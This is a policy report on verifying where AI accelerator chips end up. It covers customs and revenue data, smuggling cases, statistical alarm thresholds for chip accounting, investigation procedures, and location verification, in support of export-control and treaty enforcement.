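Trade statistics can mislead even when everyone fills in the forms correctly. Miller (2025) notes in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but records only about 3% of world chip imports, or $40 billion a year. Miller estimates that the country uses $156 billion worth of chips and makes $68 billion worth, so domestic production and recorded imports together leave about $48 billion of its use unexplained.

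Most of the missing chips enter the country inside phones, computers and other products, and customs officers record the products, not the chips inside them. The same thing happens to accelerators. One might leave Taiwan as a chip, enter Mexico on a circuit board and reach Texas in a server, so a count of US chip imports alone would miss it.

The $40 billion in US imports also includes chips made in American factories, because companies such as Intel send chips to Malaysia, Costa Rica and other countries for packaging and then bring them back. World totals can count the same chip twice because United Nations figures treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories. For example, a chip that goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong and on to Shenzhen counts as two exports.

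A shipment to Hong Kong does not necessarily end up in mainland China, either. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it gets them from Malaysia. If the sellers' claims are true, an analyst who assumes that every chip shipped to Hong Kong stays in China would put some of them in the wrong country.

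Broad customs codes make even very large changes hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. AI servers are the obvious explanation for such growth, but the category also includes laptops. It is also impossible to tell from the figures alone whether a country is building data centres or passing servers on.

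Trade figures can disagree even when governments prepare them for comparison. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare each year how much they imported and exported of certain chemicals named in the treaty, and its inspectorate compares the two sides. Many of the declarations don't match. Countries have differed over how to count mixtures, free zones and goods in transit, and in 2008 the members had to agree on what "import" and "export" meant. Server statistics have no such agreed definitions, so mismatches without diversion should be at least as common. An authority shouldn't treat a mismatch as a sign of diversion without other evidence.

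### Why Nvidia's revenue by country is a poor map

Company accounts give another set of totals, but their geographic breakdown can be even more confusing. For example, an American cloud company might order servers through its Singapore subsidiary, while an assembler in Taiwan receives the accelerators, builds the servers and sends them to a data centre in Malaysia.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
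| Where did the invoice go? | Singapore |
| Where is the customer's headquarters? | United States |
| Where did the accelerators go first? | Taiwan |
| Where do they run? | Malaysia |

All four answers are correct. A revenue table usually uses one of the first two, while an investigator mostly needs the last two.

Singapore is the best-known case of billing locations differing from shipping destinations. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, attributed 18% of revenue, or $23.7 billion, to Singapore based on billing addresses. Shipments to Singapore were worth less than 2% of revenue, or at most about $2.6 billion. Nvidia explained that customers centralise their invoices in Singapore and that the goods almost always go elsewhere. In August 2025 it added that more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore in the latest quarter was for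 customers based in the United States.

An analyst who expected every product billed to Singapore to arrive there would have counted at least $21 billion of goods as missing, more than six times the Malaysia–China gap. The fraud cases in Singapore suggest that some servers there were diverted, but the revenue figure can't be used to estimate how many.

During fiscal 2026, Nvidia began sorting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, so an American company with a billing office in Singapore now counts as American. This shows more clearly who is buying, but it makes the figures even less useful for locating the goods. Sales to a data centre that an American company runs in Malaysia, for example, now count as US revenue. Outsiders also can't check Nvidia's estimate of how much of its Taiwanese revenue really comes from the United States and Europe, because the company doesn't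 publish the underlying orders.

The change also makes revenue figures from before and after it hard to compare, because a fall in revenue attributed to Singapore could come entirely from the new definition. An authority with legal powers should ask Nvidia for the billing address, headquarters, shipping address and intended installation site of each large order. Nvidia should already have the first three in its sales records, and export-control officers need to check the installation site.

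### Estimating where AI chips end up

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the import explorer that Epoch AI released in October 2026, which combines customs records with data on domestic production to estimate how AI computing power is spread around the world. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

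The Chinese share is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier work. If smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's, China would have had about 9% of the world's computing power. This agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, since both results come from the same organisation and cover different periods.

The explorer is best for a broad view. A large difference between a country's imports and its known data centres would be a reason to look more closely, but a few thousand diverted accelerators would be too few to notice. Even ten thousand are only 0.05% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates exist. Errors in customs records also carry over into the estimates, so a server declared as "electric components" may be missing from the estimate for the country where it runs.

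Epoch AI separately estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This ownership figure is easy to confuse with the US share of chips by location, which is almost the same, but the two cover different chips. The ownership figure includes chips in Microsoft's data centres abroad and excludes those in a small American company's servers in Ohio, while the location figure does the reverse.

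### Studies of individual shipments

Commercial databases include some countries' customs declarations, which list the sender, the buyer, a description of the goods and their value. Investigators can search these for restricted products. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each.

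C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without the usual credentials. These records help confirm that restricted chips reach users in China, which an export record alone can't show.

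An earlier study by the open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. One route ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to a company in Vietnam, and from there to a company in Suzhou. Reconstructing this route required records from more than one border crossing, because each record covers only one stage.

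C4ADS's 50 shipments are worth about 0.4% of the $3.2 billion Malaysian gap, and only some of them went through Malaysia. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, since it counted only chips that the documents mention by name. A careful smuggler would write "computer components" instead of "H100", so the shipments found in these searches may come mainly from careless traders, or from traders who thought the sale was legal.

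Mirror statistics and shipment records can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A misdeclared export can produce a gap in the totals if the importer describes the goods honestly. A search of shipment records finds only goods that someone described recognisably, but it gives investigators a company to question. If China reports importing far more servers from a country than the exports that country reports sending to China, investigators could search shipment records on that route for companies that trade unusually expensive goods declared as components, then ask customs officers for the original declarations.

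Even a government can struggle to find the companies that hold imported chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (December 1, 2026) reported that Malaysia lacked proper records of its chip customers and that its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wanted Washington to supply the names. Malaysia can add up the value of the servers it imports, but it can't easily check whether the chips are still in the country without knowing which companies hold them.

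Customs totals can justify that request, and they can help an authority decide which routes and buyers to examine first. They can't establish that a particular server held restricted chips, that anyone broke the law, or that the two countries were even recording the same goods. A small gap also doesn't mean that a route is free of smuggling, because the two countries' figures will match if a smuggler gives both customs offices the same false description.

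Investigators can learn things from a single identified server that trade totals can't show. In TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), a spokesman for Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, says the company had sent the server to Malaysia. One server is too small to notice in national trade figures, but Gigabyte should know which customer received it, and investigators could ask that customer what happened next.

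## Deciding how large a gap should raise an alarm

Company records allow much finer comparisons than customs data, but some error always remains, so an authority has to decide in advance which gaps to pursue. It needs to know how many missing accelerators would do real harm and how small a loss it can reliably detect by comparing records. If it can reliably detect only losses larger than the number that would do real harm, changing the alarm threshold won't fix the problem.

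### How many missing accelerators would matter

Nuclear inspectors start from the amount of material needed for a bomb. For chips, the equivalent amount depends on the rule being enforced. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. The table shows their calculations of how long different numbers of H100s would need to reach that limit. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what an outsider could see.

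| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What the site looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very large and hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Unusually large cooling equipment for its size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 117 days | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Smaller still |

Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set the ban at 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher. It would take 100,000 H100s 117 days to reach that limit, and 10,000 would take more than three years. The same loss of chips could therefore be an emergency under one treaty and a minor problem under another.

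Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, but describe their numbers as guesses. Two proposals limit the speed of a computing cluster. They would ban clusters above the equivalent of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, and start regulating at roughly 100 and 1,000. Four of the eight proposals set no threshold. Baker and colleagues concentrate on uses of thousands of chips over several months, but add that a limit in the hundreds of thousands might be practical because the largest AI projects were near that size in early 2025. Scher and Thiergart consider 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100s and conclude that nobody can settle the question with current information.

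Others express the tolerance as a share of all computing power. Harack and colleagues say that leaving 20% of a country's hardware unchecked may or may not be acceptable, depending on why the states made the agreement. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an international deal called Plan A would seek declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power. One percent of the 20.2 million advanced chips that Epoch AI estimates exist is about 200,000 chips, and this allowance would grow with the world's stock.

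A treaty body would probably have to lower its alarm threshold over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. They also expect that a government could spread a training run over 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and could easily afford it if this made training 30% more expensive. But efficiency gains matter less if the aim is to stop a rival from catching up with the leading developers. The leaders benefit from better methods too, and their clusters keep growing, so a fixed number of missing chips becomes less important.

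For a treaty that also relies on satellites, a target somewhat below 10,000 accelerators a year seems sensible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. The four it missed were all smaller. This is only one test, and deliberate concealment could hide larger sites, but it suggests that chip accounts would be most useful for detecting smaller data centres. The target must specify a time period, because 3,000 accelerators a quarter is 12,000 a year. It also covers only new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million existing chips may be untraceable, and making the production account more precise would not help find them.

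An export-control agency can start from the size of smuggling deals when setting its alarm threshold. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Allen described eight smuggling networks that had each shown journalists evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At the $31,000 per accelerator in the Super Micro case, $100 million buys about 3,200 accelerators. That is about 0.5% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling to China through 2025, but most agencies would want to know about a deal of that size.

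### Setting the threshold

Suppose the authority estimates, rather than counts, how many packages fail at the plant in the running example. An error of one percentage point in the estimated yield changes the expected number of good packages by about 1,030 a quarter. If the standard deviation of that error is one percentage point, a plant that diverts nothing will show a gap of less than 1,030 packages in either direction in about two quarters out of three.

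The margin of 1.645 standard deviations from Miller's plutonium calculation keeps false alarms to 5% and puts the threshold at

1.645 × 1,030 ≈ 1,700 packages.

A loss of exactly 1,700 would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be twice as large, about 3,400. A loss of 1,000 would set off the alarm only 25% of the time.

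If each accelerator were only as fast as an H100, 3,400 of them could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in less than four days but would need more than nine years to reach 10^27. The same account could therefore be good enough for the looser treaty but far too coarse for the stricter one.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. To catch a loss of 1,000 with 95% probability, the authority would have to set the threshold so low that an honest plant would trigger it in three out of every four quarters. Accepting more missed losses doesn't help much either. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023), a study of a nuclear reactor monitor, sets targets of at most 5% false alarms and 10% missed detections. With those targets, the smallest loss that the chip account could reliably detect falls only from 3,400 to about 3,000. Counting the failed packages would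 help much more, because it would reduce the error.

### Combining several errors

A real balance has several errors. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared individual standard deviations. The table gives plausible figures for the packaging plant.

| Source of error | Assumption | Standard deviation in packages |
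|---|---|---|
| Failed packages | Yield uncertain by one percentage point | 1,030 |
| Half-built packages | Opening and closing counts each uncertain by 1% | 850 |
| Closing date | One day's output in the wrong quarter | 1,100 |
| Memory receipts | Uncertain by 0.1% | 100 |
| Combined | | About 1,730 |

Adding the four errors directly would give 3,080, which is too pessimistic because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. With the combined figure, the threshold is about 2,850, and the authority has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 5,700.

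The combined figure depends mostly on the largest errors. It would barely change if the plant counted memory receipts perfectly, but would fall to about 1,400 if the plant counted its failed packages exactly. An authority with a limited budget should therefore pay for a count of the reject bins before better scanners at the loading dock.

The formula doesn't work for errors that share a cause, which can add up in full like the systematic errors in plutonium accounts. Such errors can also cancel. If stocktakers overlook the same 600 half-built packages at the start and end of the quarter, the balance doesn't change. This is a good reason to count stock the same way every time, even if the method isn't perfect.

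Tolerances also add up across the system. Baker points out that each check needs a tighter limit than the overall target, or the permitted errors will together exceed it. If an authority can accept at most 10,000 missing accelerators, it can't allow 10,000 at the packaging plants, another 10,000 at the assemblers and 10,000 more among warranty returns. Baker and colleagues note that deliberate violations could add up too, since someone could combine a little unrecorded computing power in declared data centres with a little more in hidden ones.

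### A week in the wrong quarter

A mismatch in record dates can create a larger gap than all these errors. The plant ships 100,000 accelerators in a 13-week quarter, or about 7,700 a week. Suppose it counts its stock on June 30 but its shipping records for the quarter end on June 23. The accelerators shipped in the last week are in neither the stock count nor the shipping records, so the balance shows about 7,700 missing.

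If an error of this size were typical, it would raise the combined standard deviation from 1,730 to about 7,800. The authority could then reliably detect only losses above roughly 25,700, a quarter of the plant's output, and better yield figures would make almost no difference.

Most of this error disappears if the plant closes all its books and counts its half-built packages at the same moment. The plant finishes about 46 packages an hour if it runs around the clock, so a two-hour mismatch would create an error of only about 90 packages.

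An honest cut-off error reverses itself if the shipping department closes the next quarter on time. Its records will then include the 7,700 accelerators left out before, and the plant will seem to have gained them, which would not happen after a theft. But the reversal takes three months, and a dishonest plant could use that time to steal 7,700 accelerators and blame late paperwork, then give the same excuse each quarter about a different week's shipments. The authority should therefore ask for delivery records straight away.

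### When one missing serial number is enough

Item accounting removes most of this uncertainty. If every package has a registered serial number, each of the 103,093 packages that the plant started should be recorded as shipped, on site, or scrapped. Even one package with no such record is a finding, so the authority doesn't need to ask whether the gap exceeds the normal error. It also doesn't need to know the yield, because failed packages have serial numbers too.

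Some errors remain. The running example has about 1.1 million dies, stacks and packages. If scanners miss one in 10,000 of them at a handover, about 110 will have incomplete records. Staff can search for those particular items, whereas a one-percentage-point discrepancy in yield doesn't identify any items to search for. They should find most of them quickly, and the authority can concentrate on the rest.

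Serial numbers can also be faked, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. Allen quotes a report in the news outlet The Information that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other equipment. The authority still needs totals, and thresholds for them, to find dies that the foundry never registered.

### Losses that stay below the threshold

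A thief who knows that the threshold is 1,700 can take 1,000 accelerators every quarter, or 8,000 over two years. Each quarter's loss has a 25% chance of raising an alarm, and the plant can explain an occasional alarm as bad luck.

The simplest response is to add up the quarters. Over eight quarters, the expected loss grows eightfold, but independent errors grow only by a factor of the square root of eight, to about 2,900 packages with the original yield error. A test on the two-year total with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 86% chance of detecting the theft, compared with 41% for eight quarterly tests with the same overall false-alarm rate.

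The authority can run a cumulative test without waiting two years. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) applies the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method to data on a nuclear plant's operation. The test updates a score with each new observation and raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. If the normal and diverted patterns are both fully known, CUSUM gives the shortest expected delay in the worst case. A chip authority would know these patterns less well, but it could use the same method on quarterly balances.

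For the packaging plant, the authority could add each quarter's unexplained difference to the score and subtract 500, half the quarterly loss it wants to catch. It would reset the score to zero whenever it fell below zero, and raise an alarm if it rose above 3,000. The table shows one possible series in which a thief takes 1,000 accelerators a quarter.

| Quarter | Stolen so far | Unexplained difference | Score |
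|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | −300 | 300 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 3,600 |

No single quarter's gap crosses the 1,700 threshold, and in the second quarter the plant seems to have gained accelerators. The score crosses its limit in the sixth quarter. With these settings, an honest plant would cause a false alarm about once in 100 quarters, and a theft of 1,000 accelerators a quarter would take about six quarters to detect on average. A single-quarter test with equally rare false alarms would take about eleven quarters.

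Six quarters is still slow, because the thief has 6,000 accelerators by then, well above the 3,400 that the ordinary test would probably have caught if they had all been taken at once. A more patient thief who took 500 a quarter would have about 8,300 on average before the alarm, though that would take four years and the earliest chips would be losing their value. Cumulative testing limits how much a slow thief can take, but the limit may be too high for a strict treaty.

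The test also can't distinguish theft from a persistent error. If the authority assumes a 97% packaging yield and the true yield is 96%, about 1,030 packages will seem to disappear every quarter, and the score will rise just as it would with theft. Over eight quarters, the error and the theft both grow eightfold, so adding the quarters together doesn't help separate them. Counting the failed packages removes this error. The authority also has to fix the quarterly cut-off before running the test, because recording a week's output in the wrong quarter would trigger the alarm immediately.

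### False alarms across many plants

At a 5% false-alarm rate, an authority that tests 20 plants of this size every quarter should expect one false alarm a quarter even if all of them are honest. If it tests dies and memory separately, it should expect two a quarter, or eight a year. If one of the 20 plants loses 3,400 accelerators in a quarter and the authority runs one test per plant, it can expect about one true alarm and one false one, and it can't tell from the totals alone which is which.

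The authority could keep the chance of any false alarm across the 20 plants to 5% a quarter by raising each plant's threshold from 1,700 to about 2,900. The smallest loss it could detect with 95% probability would then rise from 3,400 to about 4,600.

*Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010), a study of monitoring reactors by the particles they emit, controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. This less strict method would suit an authority that can tolerate a few wasted inspections, and it allows a lower threshold when several plants have large gaps at once.

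Testing plants only one at a time would also let a group of thieves spread its thefts across them. If it took 1,000 accelerators from each of ten plants, the test at each plant would have only a 25% chance of raising an alarm. A test on the combined total would have about a 92% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000, provided that the plants' errors were independent. If the authority used the same wrong yield for all ten, the resulting errors would add up, as the thefts do, instead of partly canceling out.

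The reactor study also found that deliberate misreporting by the operator was one of the factors that most weakened its test. A chip plant could try something similar by keeping poor records. If the authority based each plant's threshold on that plant's past errors, a careless plant would get a higher threshold and could hide larger losses. It would be safer to base the threshold on what well-run plants achieve, and to treat larger errors as a fault the plant has to correct.

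## Investigating a gap

An alarm means only that a gap is larger than ordinary errors would explain. Most gaps will have innocent causes, so investigators should start with checks that need only documents and leave distant site visits until last. Before they ask any questions, they should copy the plant's records and seal its reject bins and finished stock, because checking paperwork takes days and someone could empty a storeroom overnight. The production line can keep running if inspectors log everything that leaves.

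### From paperwork to site visits

Suppose the packaging plant in the running example is 3,000 packages short in one quarter, well above its alarm threshold of 1,700. An investigation might go like this:

| Step | What investigators find | Evidence that settles it | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct clerical and timing errors | 900 packages left after the shipping books closed | Gate log and the recipient's dated receipt | 2,100 |
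| Compare both parties' transfer records | An assembler received 400 more than the plant recorded | The 400 packages, or the servers they went into | 1,700 |
| Recount stock | Stocktakers overlooked 600 half-built packages | The inspectors' own count | 1,100 |
| Examine rejects | 700 failed packages never entered the records | The packages themselves, and a retest of a sample | 400 |
| Trace serial numbers | 320 packages are at a repair centre | The centre's records and a reading of the chips' identifiers | 80 |
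| Inspect sites | 30 packages are in an undeclared warehouse | The packages, once inspectors have authenticated them | 50 |

Each explanation should reduce the gap only by the number of packages it accounts for, and the plant must not be able to use it twice. The late truck explains 900 packages if the plant also subtracts them from the next quarter's shipment count. The 700 rejects count only if they failed this quarter, because a dishonest plant could refill the bin with packages it had written off months ago. Test dates and identifiers would reveal this.

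Investigators who recount the closing stock need to check the opening count as well. If the stocktakers made the same mistake at the start of the quarter, correcting only the closing count would hide 600 missing packages.

Tracing a chip by its serial number can be slow when several resellers have owned it, since investigators may have to ask each company in turn who received the chip next. CNAS proposes that companies notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip. Investigators could then use these notifications to go straight to the last known holder.

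Asking about paperwork before inspecting suits a factory with a long history and honest-looking records. If investigators suspect that a buyer is a front company, they should inspect first, because a query about invoices would give the company time to disappear or borrow servers to show inspectors.

### Choosing servers at random

Inspectors rarely have time to check every server on a list. If they choose at random, the IAEA's formula for sampling containers gives the approximate number of checks they need, n:

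n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of servers declared, d is the number missing, and β is the acceptable chance of finding none of the missing ones. The chance that a sample of n servers leaves out a given missing server is about 1 − n/N, so the chance that it leaves out all d is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β gives the formula.

Suppose companies declare 2,000 servers and 50 are missing. For a 95% chance of finding at least one absence, β is 0.05, and

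n ≈ 2,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/50)) ≈ 116.

The number of checks depends heavily on how small a loss the authority wants to find.

| Servers missing out of 2,000 | Accelerators missing, at eight per server | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,600 | 30 |
| 50 | 400 | 116 |
| 10 | 80 | 518 |
| 5 | 40 | 901 |
| 1 | 8 | 1,900 |

A sample can reveal that servers are missing, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many. If 116 checks find three servers missing, the best estimate is about 52 missing in total, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 150, so the sensible response is a full count.

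The operator must commit to its list first and have little time to react, as with surprise inspections at nuclear plants. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require companies to guard exported AI chips against diversion, is weaker on this point. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which lists "periodic on-site audits" as one acceptable method. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the wording doesn't require random or short-notice visits, so a company could move evidence before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, although the Commerce Department could presumably fix this when it writes the detailed rules. Negotiators were still discussing the bill in November as part of the annual defence bill.

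### Authenticating the machine

The sampling formula works only if inspectors can recognise a fake. If they miss half of the fakes they check, 116 checks have about a 77% chance of exposing the loss, and inspectors would need about 233 checks to get back to 95%. If every fake fools them, they could check all 2,000 servers and find nothing wrong. An inspector who reads only labels would pass every good replica, like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

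A secret key inside the chip is much harder to copy. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how the chipmaker Infineon installs a key at the factory so that customers can confirm a chip's origin. An inspector could test an AI accelerator that has a similar key by sending it a new random number. The accelerator would digitally sign the number with its key, and the inspector would check the signature against the manufacturer's records. A recording of an earlier answer would fail because the number is different each time.

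A valid signature doesn't prove that the accelerator is in the room. A dummy server could forward the number to a genuine accelerator in another country and return that accelerator's signature, so inspectors should disconnect the server from outside networks before the test. They also need a signature from every accelerator in the server, because a thief could remove seven of the eight and use the remaining one to pass the test. The operator would have to unpack and start any boxed servers that inspectors choose.

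Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical fingerprints instead. Their prototype recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is encouraging, but an authority would need to know how often the method confused two chips among millions, and whether ageing or repairs changed the fingerprint.

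### Checking location from a distance

An inspector's visit establishes where a server was on one day, but a remote check can be much more frequent. The leading method is a ping check, in which a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. A server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. Radio links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious authority would calculate with the full speed of light, which raises the limit for a 5-millisecond reply from 500 to 750 kilometres.

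This is much less precise than GPS, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges it precise enough for export controls and harder to fake. GPS signals also pass poorly through data-centre walls. The lower precision is a problem near borders, because a chip known only to be within 500 kilometres of Hanoi could be in Vietnam or southern China.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote an October 2026 report on location checks from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The CSET team compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. It judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. In every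 scenario, ping checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

The result is plausible because each extra ping costs almost nothing, while each extra inspection requires a visit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5–12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million for a firmware update.

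Feldgoise nevertheless told Tavenner that ping checks have serious limitations, and recommended supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up leads. A quick reply shows that the key is nearby, but a smuggler who has extracted the key could leave it in Malaysia and run the chip in China. A slow reply may be caused by network congestion. A chip that doesn't reply could be in China, but it could also be broken, switched off or behind a firewall.

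Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus warns in Semiconductor Engineering that if the chip itself measures the delay, the operator of a private data centre can falsify the measurement with imitation servers. He proposes that the trusted servers authenticate their signals too.

Ping checks would probably help most by narrowing the search. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in a Reuters story that BIS has no idea which chips to prioritise once they are overseas. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 declared servers answer quickly enough to rule out China, and the other 200 are slow or silent. If all 50 missing servers are among the 200, inspectors need to visit only about 12 of those for a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing, instead of 116 of the full 2,000. The saving disappears if smugglers have extracted the keys, so inspectors should still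 visit a few of the servers that answered quickly.

Some of this technology is already in use. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 0.5% of the advanced AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist. The requirement should raise that share among the customers that investigators worry about most, but it might not cover a front company posing as an ordinary business.

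### What US inspectors can do now

The United States already checks exported goods in person through end-use checks, which cover all kinds of controlled products. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence and 1,786 after shipment. Officers posted at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the total.

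The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) explains the procedure. A specialist in the United States picks a suspicious shipment and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then visits the goods' final destination and collects evidence. The specialist records the result, and a supervisor gives it one of three ratings:

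- Favourable means that the buyer is using the goods as the rules allow.
- Unfavourable means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion.
- Unverified means that the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or the officer couldn't find it.

The auditors examined 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, of which 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS considers the nearly 20% that were unfavourable or unverified to be evidence that the checks work. These results do show that officers find problems, but BIS chose the shipments because they looked risky, so the percentage can't be applied to exports in general.

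Follow-up was poor. BIS should have opened an investigative lead after each of the 38 unfavourable checks, but it did not do so for seven. After an unverified check, staff are supposed to put the companies on a watch list within days. In one case this took 706 days, and 15 of the 94 were never added. The auditors also examined 157 checks in detail and found that 111 lacked supporting records in the main database. Without those records, a later investigator couldn't tell which machine the officer had seen.

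Staffing limits what BIS can do. In its response to the audit, BIS said it had 11 overseas officers in 2022 and 2023. A congresswoman still cited that figure in a 2026 hearing (New Kerala, 2026), but in July Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the number as 25 in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). Kessler asked Congress to fund 65 overseas officers and to raise total enforcement staff from 299 positions to 669. Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that BIS's resources were "spread thin".

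If 25 officers had done their share of the fiscal 2025 checks, each would have done about 65. At the same rate, 65 officers could do about 4,200 a year. But many officers cover several countries and dozens of countries have none, according to the text of a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). Counting thousands of servers and testing their keys would also take much longer than an ordinary visit. BIS can probably investigate a few large gaps a year this way, but not run random inspections of every foreign data centre.

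### When access or an explanation is missing

A government can use its own laws to make companies on its territory admit inspectors, but US officers abroad can't, so they depend on the host government and the company to cooperate. They can put pressure on a company through its future supplies, because BIS can add a company it couldn't verify to a public list, which brings restrictions and closer scrutiny of the company's orders.

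Under an international agreement, member governments would have to promise access in advance and enforce it at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspectorate's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a wrong accusation is embarrassing. For chips, it might be easier to let the inspectorate demand access automatically when a gap stays above the threshold for a set time, so that no government has to make an accusation.

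Inspectors can be refused entry even when they have the right to demand access. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the United Nations Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. Inspectors never fully resolved the discrepancy.

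A chip agreement should therefore specify what happens if nobody can explain a gap. The authority could count the missing chips toward the limit of the country that lost them, so that no government would gain by losing chips. It could also suspend new deliveries to the company, which would hurt a buyer that needs new accelerators every year. Suspension wouldn't require proof of diversion; Commerce restricted supplies to Megaspeed by citing only a significant risk.

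The response should depend on the size of the gap. Otherwise, an honest plant could lose its business over one bad quarter. For the last 50 packages in the example, more frequent inspections would probably be enough. The authority would keep a record of the gap and send the 50 serial numbers to repair centres, assemblers and anyone running location checks. If one of the missing accelerators turned up, investigators could reopen the case and trace it back from whoever had it.

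## Choosing which stages must report and checking that they are independent

Most innocent explanations for a gap rely on another company's records, such as a recipient's receipt. Those records are evidence only if the company under investigation couldn't easily have shaped them. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a packaging plant is hiding accelerators by under-reporting the memory it receives, and then finds that its receipts match the memory maker's shipments. An honest plant's figures would match, but a dishonest plant's would match only if the memory maker had agreed to lie too. If the chance of that is 5%, Bayes' rule puts the remaining chance that the plant is cheating at

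(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.6%.

If the plant owned the memory maker, a dishonest plant's figures would match as reliably as an honest one's, so the chance would stay at 10%.

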